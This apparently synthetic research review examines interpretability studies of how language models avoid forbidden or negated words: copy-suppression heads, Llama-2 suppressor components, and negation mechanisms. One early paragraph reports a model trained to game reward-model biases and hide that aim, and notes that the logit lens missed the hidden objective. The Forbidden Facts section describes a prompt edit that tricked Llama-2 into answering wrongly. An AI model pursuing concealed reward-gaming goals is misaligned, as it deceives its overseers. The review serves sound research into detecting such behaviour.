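The concepts in these experiments, such as citrus fruits and white bears, came from the prompt, whereas a habitual output comes from the model's weights. If a model tends to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, its weights supply the word even when the prompt doesn't contain it. When the prompt forbids "Paris" by name, the word has both sources, and a readout does not show which one it reflects. Testing for a stored habit therefore requires a prompt that leaves the word out.

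In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo. The word was not in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to produce. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders were both effective at recovering the word. Methods that used only the model's text also worked, so access to the activations was not essential.

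This is clearer evidence than the white bear study that a model can represent a word it does not say, because the representation cannot come from the prompt. But the model needs to represent the secret word to give good hints about it. A model that has learned to avoid em dashes does not need to represent the dash, so any representation of it might be much weaker.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar trace of a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used in post-training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. At the start of the model's replies, the Jacobian lens often ranked "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The Jacobian lens found neither word in a model without the hidden objective. The logit lens missed both words in the trained model,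 so a negative result can depend on the method.

The search was easier than a real investigation would be, because Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective and could count the two relevant words. An investigator who didn't know the objective would have to pick those two words out of a list that mostly contained words such as "assistant" and "chat". The objective is also easy to put into words, whereas a bulleted list or a preference for short paragraphs may not correspond to any single token.

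Some formatting habits seem to bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model had to state the width instead, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed its answer. The model evidently tracked the width in both cases, but it produced the line breaks through some other mechanism. A habit of using dashes or bullets could work the same way, in which case the lens might show no sign of it, whether or not an instruction had suppressed it.

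The best evidence about the role of an unnamed concept comes from an experiment in which the model had to avoid an obvious answer. Each prompt implied something without stating it. For example, a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. The model had to name the country in one condition and a country the sentence was not describing in the other. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items on which the model did both tasks reliably and removed the "France" direction from the residual stream.

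Removing the representation of "France" from the layers between 75% and 92% of the way through the model made the word less likely in both conditions, which suggests that these layers prepare it for output. Removing the representation from the layers between 38% and 54% hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. The model apparently uses the earlier representation to keep the word out of its answer.

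Selecting items on which the model already performed well could exaggerate this effect, because any disturbance would tend to worsen the results. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues made an equally large change along the direction for a different concept in the same category. Failures increased only slightly, so the effect seems to depend specifically on the representation of the implied concept.

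In this experiment, removing the representation of a word made the model worse at avoiding it. Ramnauth and Scassellati had raised the possibility that a model has to keep representing a concept in order to avoid it, but their probes could not test this. Given this result, a forbidden word that is easy to detect in the middle layers may be a sign that suppression is working, and trying to erase it there could make the model more likely to say it. The experiment covers only short answers in one family of models, and it used prompts that required a different answer instead of forbidding a word outright. It is still the most direct evidence in these studies that a model's internal representation of a suppressed output can help the model avoid it.

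## Finding which components carry out the suppression

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the representation of "France" from Claude's middle layers, the model became worse at avoiding the word. This narrows the search to a range of layers, but most components in those layers probably have little to do with avoiding a word. Other researchers have looked for the individual components that lower a word's score, and several found the same kind of attention head. This kind of head accounts for only part of how a model avoids a word.

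### Two ways to measure a component's effect

Direct logit attribution splits a word's logit into each component's contribution. To calculate one contribution, researchers multiply each number in the component's output by the matching number in the word's unembedding vector and add the results. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, a head wrote (−2, 1) to it, and the unembedding vector for "Paris" was (2, 0). The head would contribute −2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = −4 to the logit of "Paris".

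The table shows the contributions to "Paris" in an invented model.

| Component | No prohibition | "Paris" forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | +6 | +6 |
| Head A | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | −4 |
| Head C | 0 | +1 |
| Logit of "Paris" | 6 | 3 |

Suppose head A marks the forbidden word and head B lowers the probability of marked words only. Attribution would identify head B as a suppressor but not head A, even though the suppression depends just as much on head A.

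Activation patching can reveal which components carry out the suppression. Researchers run the model on the prompts with and without the prohibition, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and let the later components recompute their outputs. If they copy head A's output from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, head A's mark disappears, head B no longer suppresses "Paris", and the logit of "Paris" rises from 3 to 7. If the only other option is "Lyon", with a logit of 4, the probability of "Paris" rises from 27% to 95%.

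Patching head B also raises the logit to 7, and so does patching both heads together. Adding the two separate effects would wrongly predict 11, so patching results for single components can't be added up. The results also depend on the second prompt. If that prompt forbids "Rome" instead of forbidding nothing, the comparison cancels out the effects shared by all prohibitions and leaves only those specific to forbidding "Paris".

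### A head that suppresses copying

The most detailed description of a suppressor head comes from a model that does not follow instructions at all. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. They concentrated on head 7 in layer 10, or L10H7 for short, with both numbers counted from 0. It works in three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

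1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", because "love" is already in the text.
2. At the last position, the head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token made its own logit one of the ten that the head lowered most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token matched the token itself better than it matched any other token the head could attend to.

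McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except these two behaviours. On ordinary web text, the reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function, since many explanations of attention heads cover only one narrow task. They also found heads of this kind in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in the Pythia models, which come from another developer.

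One speculative explanation for the suppressor head is that early components copy too readily and the head corrects them. *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026) gives this some support. The study identifies the strongest suppressor head in fully trained models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then traces each head back through training. Copying a repeated name was already harming the models' predictions before the suppression developed. This is the order we would expect if suppression forms to correct copying.

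A prompt that forbids "Paris" and asks for the capital of France meets both of the head's conditions, because the model predicts "Paris" and the word is already in the text. A head like L10H7 could therefore lower "Paris" without any information about the words "do not". It would do the same after "please use the word Paris", so it cannot fully explain how a model follows a prohibition.

Copy suppression can also make other components look less important than they are when researchers switch them off. Without the heads that predict a repeated word, L10H7 has nothing left to suppress, so the word's logit falls by less than it otherwise would, an effect called self-repair. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name.

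### Thirty-five components in Llama-2

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied explicit prohibitions rather than ordinary text. They told Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 Meta model, to answer truthfully in one word but never say a forbidden word, then had it complete a fact such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was the correct answer, "California", in the conflict version, and "Florida" or something unrelated, such as "floor", in the control.

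Forbidding the right answer made its odds more than 1,000 times lower, on average, than forbidding a wrong answer did. This is a drop of about 7 in its logit, which would take an answer with a probability of 0.95 to less than 0.02. The average somewhat overstates the instruction's effect, because Wang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the odds fell at least 100-fold.

The researchers divided the model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 feed-forward layers, and the vector for the input token. In the sum that produces the control answer, they replaced one component's contribution at a time with its contribution from the conflict run and recorded the change in the right answer's log-odds. Then they replaced the components cumulatively, starting with the most suppressive. Replacing the top 35 (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers) produced as much suppression as replacing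 all 1,057.

Some of the other 1,022 components raise the forbidden word, so the 35 match only the net effect of the whole model. The method also leaves later components unchanged when it replaces an earlier one, so in the invented example it would find head B and miss head A. The 35 are therefore the components that lower the forbidden word in the final sum, and others may pass them the information about which word to lower.

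The number hardly changed with the size of the model.

| Model | Average reduction in odds | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | about 1,100-fold | 35 |
| Llama-2 13B | about 18,000-fold | 36 |
| Llama-2 70B | about 6,000-fold | 34 |

Many of the heads resemble L10H7. The ten most important ones gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the rest, and their weights tended to make whatever token they attended to less likely. They also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, which fits a mechanism that responds to words the model is about to output.

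The heads differed widely in how much they attended to the forbidden word. The most important one, L18H9, gave it 57.1% of its attention, while L31H27, also among the top heads, gave it only 0.04%. Another head attended more to the forbidden word than L31H27 did and had more suppressive weights, yet it was not among the 35. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why even one of the suppressor heads attends where it does, and they describe the mechanism as a collection of messy heuristics.

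When the right answer was forbidden, the model usually gave the most probable answer that was not a variant of it. For example, if it ranked "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" in that order, it answered "Tennis". Suppression seems to have removed the top answers and left the rest of the ranking mostly unchanged, so the model gave a wrong answer even though the prompt had also told it to be truthful.

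### The word "California" in the wrong place

Wang and colleagues noticed that one suppressor head, L27H29, attended to "California" even when the prompt forbade some other word. They exploited this in a prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge that forbade the unrelated word "floor". They added two words so that the prompt described "an obedient assistant from California". The probability of the correct answer, "California", dropped from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

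To confirm the cause, they copied the suppressors' outputs back from the run without the extra words.

| Components restored | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Top suppressor head | 37.3% |
| Top three suppressor heads | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four feed-forward layers | 94.3% |

Seven components were enough to undo nearly all the damage. The extra words had divided the odds of "California" by about 120. An actual prohibition divided the odds of the right answer by about 1,100 on average, so mentioning the word in an innocent place had about two-thirds of the effect in logits.

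This helps with a problem in Rana's experiment, which had no prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it. In Llama-2, at least for this example, mentioning the word produced much of the suppression. However, the prompt still forbade "floor", and the heads may suppress words only when the prompt forbids something. A version that forbids no word would test this.

The attack is also a hand-picked case, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often an innocent word has this effect. The same change worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, which responded "Sure thing!", but they found no such attack on the 70-billion-parameter model. That model may be better at distinguishing a prohibition from a mention, though they had searched for suitable heads in detail only in the smallest model.

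### When copy suppression helps the habit

Suppressor heads do not always work against habitual outputs. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 Small gave the memorised answer 4% of the time, while Pythia-6.9B did so 30% of the time.

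Direct logit attribution showed that two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the contributions favouring "Apple" over "Google" in GPT-2. The same heads suppress copying in the work of McDougall and colleagues. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple".

Here the habitual output is "Apple", and the suppressor heads favor it by making the word in the prompt less likely. If the prompt said "do not say Apple", the same heads would make "Apple" less likely, because they act on a word because it is in the prompt, whether or not it is habitual. In the Memo Trap proverbs, such heads could even reduce the probability of the word that the instruction asks for.

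Ortu and colleagues tested the heads' influence by multiplying their attention to "Google" by five. This raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to 50%, although it changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. A similar change to three values in Pythia raised the share from 30% to 50%. The heads clearly affect the output, but in two replications the result depended heavily on the prompts.

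*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the heads suppress false statements or copying in general. The researchers replaced the false statement with the true one, so that the prompt and the model's learned knowledge both supported "Apple". Boosting the heads now made the right answer less likely. At a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 and Pythia gave it less than 70% of the time, and Pythia mostly produced words such as "the" or "also" instead. This is good evidence for general copy suppression, because heads that targeted false statements would not have suppressed the true one.

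In 62% of the prompts used for GPT-2, the memorised answer was also part of the subject's name, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". When Campregher and colleagues boosted the heads tenfold, GPT-2 gave the memorised answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. Suppressing one copied word may therefore have let the model copy another, with little recall from memory. The effect of individual heads also varied with the subject matter. One Pythia head favoured the word from the prompt when the answer was a location and the memorised answer when it was a language.

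Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They found one head that strongly favoured copying, but support for the memorised answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

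Changing the prompt was about as effective as editing the model. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the memorised answer on half the prompts without any change to its heads. The original prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, which strongly encourages copying. Boosting the heads as well raised the share of memorised answers to about 64%, but nearly a third of the answers were then neither the memorised word nor the one in the prompt.

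### How habit strength predicts violations

Researchers studying Llama-2 and GPT-2 looked for components using prompts on which the model usually behaved the same way. Rana instead used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared prompts on which an instruction worked with prompts on which it failed. The 2,500 prompts include idioms, facts, common-sense questions and some deliberately surreal sentences. With the obvious answer forbidden, the model produced 16 random samples for each prompt, 40,000 in total.

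The latest version of the paper fits this curve to the results:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

For a weak habit with a P0 of 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. For a strong habit with a P0 of 0.9, the number is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. Even at a P0 of 1, the predicted rate is only 45%, so the instruction usually worked.

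The curve describes the average well enough to show that strong habits are harder to suppress, but it does not show how suppression works. If the instruction lowered every forbidden word's logit by the same amount, a drop of about 2.7 would reduce a P0 of 0.9 to 39% and a P0 of 0.1 to less than 1%, far below the 6% on the curve. The instruction's effect must therefore have varied considerably between prompts, which fits Rana's finding that naming the word sometimes raised its probability.

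The smooth shape of the curve is also less certain than it looks. These are the violation rates from the first version, which used a slightly different calculation of P0:

| P0 | Prompts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,193 | 9.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 162 | 20.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 103 | 20.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 126 | 20.8% |
| 0.8 or above | 916 | 46.3% |

The rate barely changed across the three middle groups, while the curve fitted to these data rises from about 15% to 31% between their midpoints. Most prompts lie at the two ends, so the ends largely determine the fit. The first version also reports a narrow uncertainty range for the slope, 2.21 to 2.33. That is about what 40,000 independent samples would produce, but each prompt supplied 16 of those samples, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

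### What happens in the last layers

Rana used the logit lens to track the forbidden word through the layers. Runs with and without a violation looked alike at first, then diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28.

Some of this divergence is inevitable because Rana sorted the runs by whether the forbidden word was the final answer, so its probability had to be higher at the end of the failed runs. The layer where the curves separate is more informative, but the lens works poorly in earlier layers. In the first version, it gave the word a probability below 0.0001 in all runs up to about layer 20. The runs could have differed earlier in a way the lens does not detect.

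The first version also measured how much attention and the feed-forward layer changed the word's probability in layer 27, with the prohibition in the prompt:

| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Violated | −0.13 | +0.39 |

Attention made the forbidden word less likely, while the feed-forward layer made it more likely. Attention suppressed the word more in the failures than in the successes, so too little suppression by attention in this layer did not cause the failures. Rana concludes that the feed-forward layers overwhelmed the suppression.

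The fourfold difference between the feed-forward contributions may be misleading, however, because the table gives changes in probability. Raising a logit by 2 turns a probability of 0.02 into 0.13, a gain of 0.11, but turns 0.40 into 0.83, a gain of 0.43. If the forbidden word was already more probable in the failures when it reached layer 27, the feed-forward layer could have raised its logit by the same amount in successes and failures. Reporting the contributions in logits would remove this ambiguity.

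Rana tested for a causal role using activation patching on 769 prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8. In the first version, the experiment took the run with the prohibition and replaced its whole residual stream at one layer with that from the run without the prohibition. Patching at layers 0 to 22 lowered the probability of the forbidden word by as much as 0.22. Patching at layer 23 had almost no effect, and patching at layers 24 to 27 raised the probability by up to 0.07. Rana takes this as confirmation that the last layers drive the violations.

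The results are hard to interpret that way. After the last layer, the vector at the final position alone determines the next word, so replacing it with the vector from the other run must restore the word's original probability, whatever caused the violation. In the same version, the instruction had lowered that probability by about 0.19 on average across all prompts, so a rise of only 0.07 is surprisingly small.

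The decrease in the early layers is also odd, because removing information about the prohibition should make the forbidden word more likely. One possible reason is that the two prompts differ in length, so copied vectors may end up next to the wrong words and disrupt how the model processes the question. Patching one head or feed-forward layer at a time, with matching positions, would be a much better test. Rana lists finer patching as future work.

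### Why attention to the forbidden word does not predict failure

The first version made the stronger claim that 87.5% of failures were due to "priming", meaning that the instruction activated the word it was supposed to suppress. Rana compared the model's attention to the forbidden word in the instruction with its attention to the words "do not". If the forbidden word received more attention, or if its probability rose, Rana counted the failure as priming. The other 12.5% counted as "override", in which the instruction lowered the word's probability but not enough.

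The latest version adds the missing comparison with successes. The attention pattern appears in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. About a quarter of the prompts ended in failure when the model always chose the most probable token. Seeing the pattern on a prompt therefore lowers the estimated chance of failure only slightly, from 25.0% to 24.4%. The pattern is practically useless for predicting failures and cannot show that priming caused them.

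Copy suppression offers a simple explanation for this. A head such as L10H7 has to attend to the forbidden word to lower its probability, so strong attention to the word may be part of successful suppression.

The first version also reported that the instruction lowered the word's probability by 22.8 percentage points in successes and only 5.2 in failures. This comparison is partly circular, because the size of the drop helps determine whether a prompt counts as a success. If two prompts have a P0 of 0.9 and the instruction lowers the probability to 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other, the model will choose the forbidden word in the first case but probably not in the second. Sorting the prompts by outcome then guarantees a smaller drop among the failures, even if the variation between prompts is random. The latest version acknowledges this problem.

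The first version's P0 also counted some probability twice. It added the probability of "Paris" to that of "Paris" followed by a full stop, even though the first already includes the second, so totals could exceed 1. In one example, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.92 and left it at 0.82, which implies a starting value of 1.74. The later calculation avoids this by counting a word only if it ends there.

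A rise in a word's probability is better evidence that naming the word can backfire, and it occurred in only 27% of the failures, not 87.5%. Other differences in the prompt may have caused some of those increases.

### Avoiding an answer that the prompt does not name

A model may also need to avoid a word that isn't in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a suitable answer. They tested eight models, including some from 2026, and counted how often each one repeated its correct answer to the ordinary question.

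| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

The models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, which resembles Rana's result for habit strength. But the questions are unusual, and a model might treat "not" as a typo. A request for "a city that is not the capital of Spain" would be clearer. The failure rates may therefore overstate how badly these models handle ordinary negation.

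Yoon and colleagues analysed the internals of four open models, using only questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer. They patched the connections between groups of words to see how the effect of "not" reached the end of the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" acted mostly through the words "the capital of", which it affected in layers 8 to 11. These words and others then affected the final position in layers 22 to 25. The direct connection from "not" to the final position had little effect.

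Negation changed the residual stream at the final position in a similar direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This is causal evidence for a general negation signal, but one direction at one layer is not the whole mechanism, since more than half the answers did not revert.

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the components that respond to the signal and found three kinds of change:

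1. Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
2. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
3. Some units in the feed-forward layers raise particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

Restoring the attention heads' outputs from "Spain" to their values without negation increased the model's preference for "Madrid" again. The prompt does not contain "Madrid", so a head like L10H7 cannot suppress it by attending to it. The models must avoid the answer in another way, plausibly by reducing its retrieval.

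The third change also explains a particular kind of failure. Under negation, the models tend to favour certain answers. Favouring "Paris" helps with a question about Spain but causes a mistake with one about France. Models repeated the forbidden answer much more often when it was also the one they favoured.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models suppress the original answer and do not use it to work out what to exclude. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on Claude suggests the opposite, because removing the representation of "France" made Claude more likely to answer "France". Both results could be right, since different models may use different methods. Gurnee and colleagues also explicitly asked for a country that the text was not describing, which may have encouraged Claude to identify the described country first. Running the same prompts and interventions on one open model would help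 settle this.

### One mechanism or many

The studies differ in what they asked the model to avoid and in how precisely they located the cause.

| Study | Models analysed | Is the suppressed word in the prompt? | What it located |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 Small | Yes, in ordinary text | One head that lowers copied words |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2, three sizes | Yes, as a forbidden word | About 35 heads and feed-forward layers |
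| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-6.9B | Yes, in a false statement | Two heads in GPT-2, three in Pythia |
| Rana | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes, as a forbidden word | A range of late layers |
| Yoon and colleagues | Four open models, 4 to 12 billion parameters | No | Heads and feed-forward units that change the answer |

It is well established that some attention heads attend to a word in the prompt and make the model less likely to output it. Different teams found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, and changing them changes the output. They probably contribute in many cases where a model obeys an instruction not to use a word, because the instruction usually names the word.

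The evidence is against a single mechanism, though. Seven of the 35 components in Llama-2 are feed-forward layers, and the heads among the 35 behave differently from one another. The negation study found suppression when the prompt contained no copy of the word to attend to. Even in tasks where the prompt does contain the word, the heads found in GPT-2 had no clear equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Models may also differ in whether they use the information they represent. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes a patching test on 100 scenarios in which an easy answer ignores a constraint. The researchers copied an activation from a prompt that made the constraint explicit into another prompt where it also applied. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer over the easy one from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had no measurable effect, although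 a probe could detect the constraint in that model with 88% accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B may not have used the information, or it may have used another copy in a different layer or position.

Llama-2 70B, from 2023, is the largest model in which any of these studies identified individual components. It needed about as many components as the 7-billion-parameter version, so suppression might remain fairly concentrated as models grow. But all three sizes studied belong to one family, and later models have had much more training in following instructions.

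None of the studies examined a habit of punctuation or formatting. "Do not use em dashes" names the dash without containing the character, so an attention head that lowers the probability of repeating earlier tokens may have nothing to attend to until the model has written its first dash. Adding the character to the instruction would give such a head something to suppress, but could also make the dash more likely. Counting dashes under both wordings would be easy, and in an open model, patching could then show whether the same heads are involved.
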